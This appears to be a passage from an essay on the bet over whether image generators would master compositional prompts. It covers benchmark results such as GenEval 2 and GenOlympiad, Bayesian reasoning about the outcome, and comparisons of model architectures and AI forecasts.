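Image generators now do very well on simple combinations. GenEval tests one or two objects at a time, with colours, positions and counts of up to four. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people grade pictures generated from GenEval's prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% of the prompts right after a language model had rewritten them in more detail. DALL-E 2 had failed on such two-object scenes in 2022.

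The team built GenEval 2 because the original had become too easy. Its 800 prompts combine between three and ten elements, where an element is an object, an attribute, a relation or a count. "Three pink pigs" has three elements. A typical harder prompt describes four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. A picture passes only if every element is right. The table gives the share of pictures that human graders passed, using the original wording and about 50 prompts at each level.

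| Elements in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 58% |
| 4 | 58% | 46% |
| 5 | 42% | 40% |
| 6 | 36% | 34% |
| 7 | 18% | 10% |
| 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 12% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 2% |

Alibaba's Qwen-Image, with rewritten prompts, had the best overall score, at 35.8%. Models got individual elements right far more often. Gemini got 84% of them right overall, with 99% of objects and 91% of attributes correct, but only about 70% of counts and positions.

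Gemini's pass rate falls more steeply on longer prompts than the accumulation of small errors would explain. If Gemini got each element right 84.4% of the time, independently, it would pass about 60% of three-element prompts and 18% of ten-element ones. It actually passed 58% and 4%. Longer prompts contain more of the counts and relations that Gemini tends to get wrong, which may explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that each element becomes harder to get right as more are added, which is what Alexander's working-memory explanation would predict.

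A model with these scores could still win the bet. Alexander's scenes have roughly seven elements each. If a model had an 18% chance of drawing each scene correctly, and attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 86% of the time. But it would almost never get all five scenes right on the first try, as GPT-4o did. Either GPT-4o was much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or Alexander's scenes were easier than their length suggests. None of his scenes includes two or more of the same thing, while GenEval 2 prompts include up to seven. Kamath and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

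Newer models have improved, but researchers can still write prompts that the models fail to follow. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, tested more than 20 models on 801 prompts, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131 and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the image generators, meeting every hard requirement on 23.9% of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 met them all on 14.9%, and GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI offers to developers, on 5.2%.

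These percentages are a poor measure of how well models follow everyday prompts or ones like Alexander's. Hu and colleagues tested their candidate prompts on five leading models and dropped the easy ones, so the scores were low partly because of how the prompts were chosen. Many prompts also require arithmetic, physics or specialist knowledge. The category closest to Alexander's scenes covers things that contradict common sense, and Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8% on it.

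One of their experiments bears on Alexander's guess about planning. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, and its score on prompts that required a calculation rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. But its score on spatial and three-dimensional reasoning fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Planning evidently helps a model work out what to draw, but here it did not help with where to draw it.

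Binding errors also return when prompts become very long. *Graph2Scene* (2026) compares several research methods on such prompts and reports that all of them left out objects, lost attributes or applied them to the wrong objects, and missed many relations.

Marcus's prediction has another year to run. Hu and colleagues used an AI model to generate about 1,600 ideas for hard prompts, and 801 passed their checks for quality and difficulty, so failures were still easy to find in late 2026. But half of their prompts were at least 169 words long, while Alexander's were a single line. Keleher's spider is a better example of the failures Marcus had in mind, which would be evident "even to a teenager".

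## What the bet shows about the speed and causes of progress

When Alexander declared victory in September 2022, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the result fitted a general finding that AI progress is "faster than expected". The result also made him more certain that scaling and normal progress can sometimes solve even very difficult problems. He soon had to withdraw the claim of victory, and nearly three years passed before he clearly won.

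### What the three months measured

Google announced Imagen in May 2022, a month before Alexander and Vitor made their bet. Alexander took three months to find someone at Google who would run his prompts, and he acknowledged that the model had probably been good enough all along. So even if the raters had agreed that Imagen passed, the three months would have reflected how long he took to get access to it. A pass would have shown that Vitor was wrong about what models could already do when he made the bet, but little about how fast they were improving.

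Comparing Imagen with DALL-E 2 doesn't help much either. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 only a month before Google announced Imagen, so the gap between their scores mostly reflects differences between the companies' designs.

Alexander had claimed only "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress were enough for gains in compositionality. After Marcus criticised the post, Alexander stood by those words but agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how confident to be after five examples. He then withdrew his claim of victory in *Open Thread 245*; the entry on his *Mistakes* page is dated 8 October 2022. He didn't say whether he was also withdrawing the conclusion about progress, but Surge AI's raters had clearly passed only one of Imagen's five scenes, which is weak support for a claim about AI in general.

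A more modest prediction in the same post did better. Alexander wrote that he would be surprised if image generators got stuck at Imagen's level, and they improved beyond it.

### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

Alexander won a bet with a three-year deadline, but he had also made two faster forecasts in 2022.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Alexander: most of the problems would go away with "a few months" of research | After three months, Imagen clearly passed one prompt out of five |
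| Alexander: DALL-E 3 would solve them all in "a year or two" | In January 2024, DALL-E 3 passed two |
| Vitor: a real fix would take something close to human-level AI | In June 2025, GPT-4o passed all five |

OpenAI released DALL-E 3 within two years, but it didn't solve all the problems. The Metaculus forecasters who expected a win in 2023 were also too optimistic.

When Vitor conceded, he wrote that he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot". He pointed out that it took many versions of these models to get simple one-line prompts right, and that he would have won if the deadline had been two years.

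He is probably right about the two years. DALL-E 3 was one prompt short in January 2024, and the next claim that a model had passed came that September. But Surge AI tested only two models in January, and a slightly more generous ruling on one fox picture would have given Alexander the win after 19 months.

Vitor's original claim was about what a solution would require, and he gave no date, so it is harder to accept that he was only slightly too pessimistic. If these five scenes were a fair test of that claim, he was wrong about how hard the problem was, however close he came on the deadline. If they were too easy, as he now thinks, the result is weak evidence about his claim either way.

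### How much a win near the deadline should count

One reader of the victory post argued that neither Alexander nor Vitor needed to change his mind much. The reader compared the deadline to a bookmaker's line, which is set where the two sides balance, and reasoned that a result so close to it was nearly a draw.

That isn't a good argument, because neither man expected a model to pass around June 2025. Alexander expected it much sooner and Vitor much later, so a pass near the deadline counts against both expectations.

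Another reader replied that Vitor had taken an extreme position, arguing that he was predicting almost no progress in three years because three correct images out of 50 could lose him the bet. That is a little unfair to Vitor, because the three images had to be of three different scenes, and DALL-E 3 failed even though it got 11 images right. Still, Alexander didn't need a reliable model to win, and GPT-4o did far better than he needed.

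How much the win should change someone's mind depends on how likely each view had made it. Suppose someone starts out giving even odds to two views: that ordinary progress will soon fix the problem, and that current models lack something essential. The numbers here are only illustrative. If the first view gave Alexander a 90% chance of winning and the second gave him 20%, then after his win the probability of the first view is

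0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

If the second view had given him a 60% chance, the probability would rise only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

Vitor accepted even stakes, which suggests he put Alexander's chance of winning below 50%. Someone with Marcus's view could have put it higher, since Marcus thinks developers can train a model to handle known problems without finding a general solution. But anyone who chose 60% in advance would also have had to treat a loss for Alexander as strong evidence against the first view, cutting its probability from 50% to 20% in this example.

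Critics therefore needed to say how easy the prompts were before they knew the result. Vitor only said they were a bit too easy after he lost. He may be right, but Alexander's win should still count against what Vitor believed when he made the bet.

The timing can be included too. Suppose the first view had split its 90% into 60% for a pass in the first two years and 30% for a pass in the third, while the second view had split its 20% into 5% and 15%. A pass in the first two years would have raised the probability of the first view from 50% to about 92%. A pass in the third year raises it to

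0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15) ≈ 0.67.

So the first reader was partly right. On these numbers, a late win still favours Alexander's side, but it is much weaker evidence than an early one.

### Why the scores don't give a rate of progress

The graders, the prompts and the number of attempts all changed from one round to the next, so the rise in scores from zero in June 2022 to one, two, three and finally five isn't reliable evidence of steady progress.

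With only five prompts, a single disputed picture, such as DALL-E 3's fox, can also change the score by 20 percentage points.

The pass rule can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden breakthrough. A model gets ten attempts at each scene, so a modest rise in its share of correct images can turn a likely loss into an almost certain win. Once a model passes all five prompts, the score can't show any further improvement.

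Davis's tests give a somewhat better idea of the pace, because he graded the same prompts himself each time. In July 2025 ChatGPT succeeded on most of the prompts it had failed in November 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o's image generation between the two tests, which suggests that much of the improvement came in one step.

### Whether the models got bigger or just different

In June 2022 Alexander predicted on Astral Codex Ten that the model that solved these problems would be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". By September he was crediting "simple scaling and normal progress". The June claim can be checked, at least roughly, against how the models work, but the September claim is much easier to satisfy because normal progress can include new methods.

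*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* describes how DALL-E 2 draws a picture in two main steps. One part of the model turns the prompt into a CLIP embedding, here a list of 1,024 numbers. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and gradually cleans it up into a small picture that matches the list, and two further models enlarge it. If the list doesn't record that the lipstick belongs to the fox, the diffusion model has to get that information some other way.

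OpenAI's researchers also fed the prompt directly to the diffusion model, hoping it would learn which property goes with which object, but this helped very little. GLIDE, which did better with the coloured cubes, has no such embedding step. So DALL-E 2's binding errors came at least partly from its design, and a larger model with the same design might have kept making them.

**Imagen** also uses diffusion, but without that embedding step. Its text encoder gives the diffusion model a separate set of numbers for each piece of the prompt instead of a single summary. Google found that enlarging the encoder helped more than enlarging the diffusion model. This is the best evidence for Alexander's original guess about a better language model, because the researchers changed the size and kept the design the same. But the version of Imagen that Alexander tested clearly passed only one of his prompts.

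Parti produces a picture as a sequence of small coded pieces called tokens, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. It doesn't use diffusion. Alexander gave it two passes in 2022, one fewer than he gave Imagen.

GPT-4o appears to produce image tokens too, though OpenAI has described its design only in outline. One reader noticed that it seemed to draw pictures from the top down, which would be consistent with producing tokens in sequence. GPT-4o handles text and images in one model, whereas ChatGPT wrote prompts for DALL-E 3, a separate image generator.

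Some of Alexander's readers thought the switch to tokens explained GPT-4o's success, and others credited the combination of text and pictures. The second explanation looks stronger. Parti already used tokens in 2022 and did no better than Imagen, so tokens can't be enough by themselves. Combining text and pictures lets the part that draws use what a large language model has learned about sentences. This is still an inference from a few models that differ in many other ways, including their training data.

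Readers reported conflicting results with Flux, a diffusion model that uses a text encoder Google released in 2019. One had success with the fox and newspaper scene, while another ran the bet's prompts and said it failed nearly all of them. Their tests therefore don't settle whether better training of an older design could have been enough to draw such scenes.

GPT-4o was clearly more than an enlarged DALL-E 2, so Alexander's narrow prediction was wrong. Scaling probably still accounted for much of the improvement, since GPT-4o draws on language ability that came from years of building larger language models. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much, because the company hasn't disclosed the model's size. To measure scaling's contribution, researchers would have to train both kinds of model at several sizes on the same data.

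The result doesn't support the critics' account of what was needed either. OpenAI passed the test without human-level AI, and it has given no sign that GPT-4o uses the explicit symbol manipulation Marcus expected in the next paradigm. Marcus replied under the victory post that his main claim in 2022 had been narrower, that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. A better image generator with a new design doesn't contradict that claim.

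Alexander had also moved away from his 2022 position. In his victory post on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the planning skills needed for the hardest prompts might emerge from scaling, or that developers might have to add them by hand. One reader remarked that he and Marcus now seemed to agree on much, but that Alexander stressed how far scaling had already taken the models while Marcus stressed what else they would need.

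### Other forecasts and another bet

Larger sets of forecasts give a better test of whether AI progress is faster than people expect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions about 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
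| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters already expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts were still too low on cybersecurity and far too low on revenue, but very close on two of the tests and too high on software. So even in a single year, some things moved faster than expected and others did not.

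Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. This is a reason not to treat the result of a bet like Alexander's as strong evidence of who is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

By contrast, the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet in 2022 that AI would reach at most one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. These included high scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, a robot that could handle dishes at close to human speed, and a Tesla that could drive 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake. Barnett conceded within a year, before he had lost, because he thought he very likely would.

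He gave his reasons on the prediction market Manifold, under the question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He had expected AI to advance too slowly, and he hadn't checked the milestones against past trends. If he had checked, he would have seen he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

Barnett's list of milestones favoured his opponents much as ten attempts per prompt favoured Alexander, because a few successes were enough to decide the bet. A commenter later noted that AI had passed all the knowledge and mathematics tests on the list, but that the robot and the car had still not met their targets.
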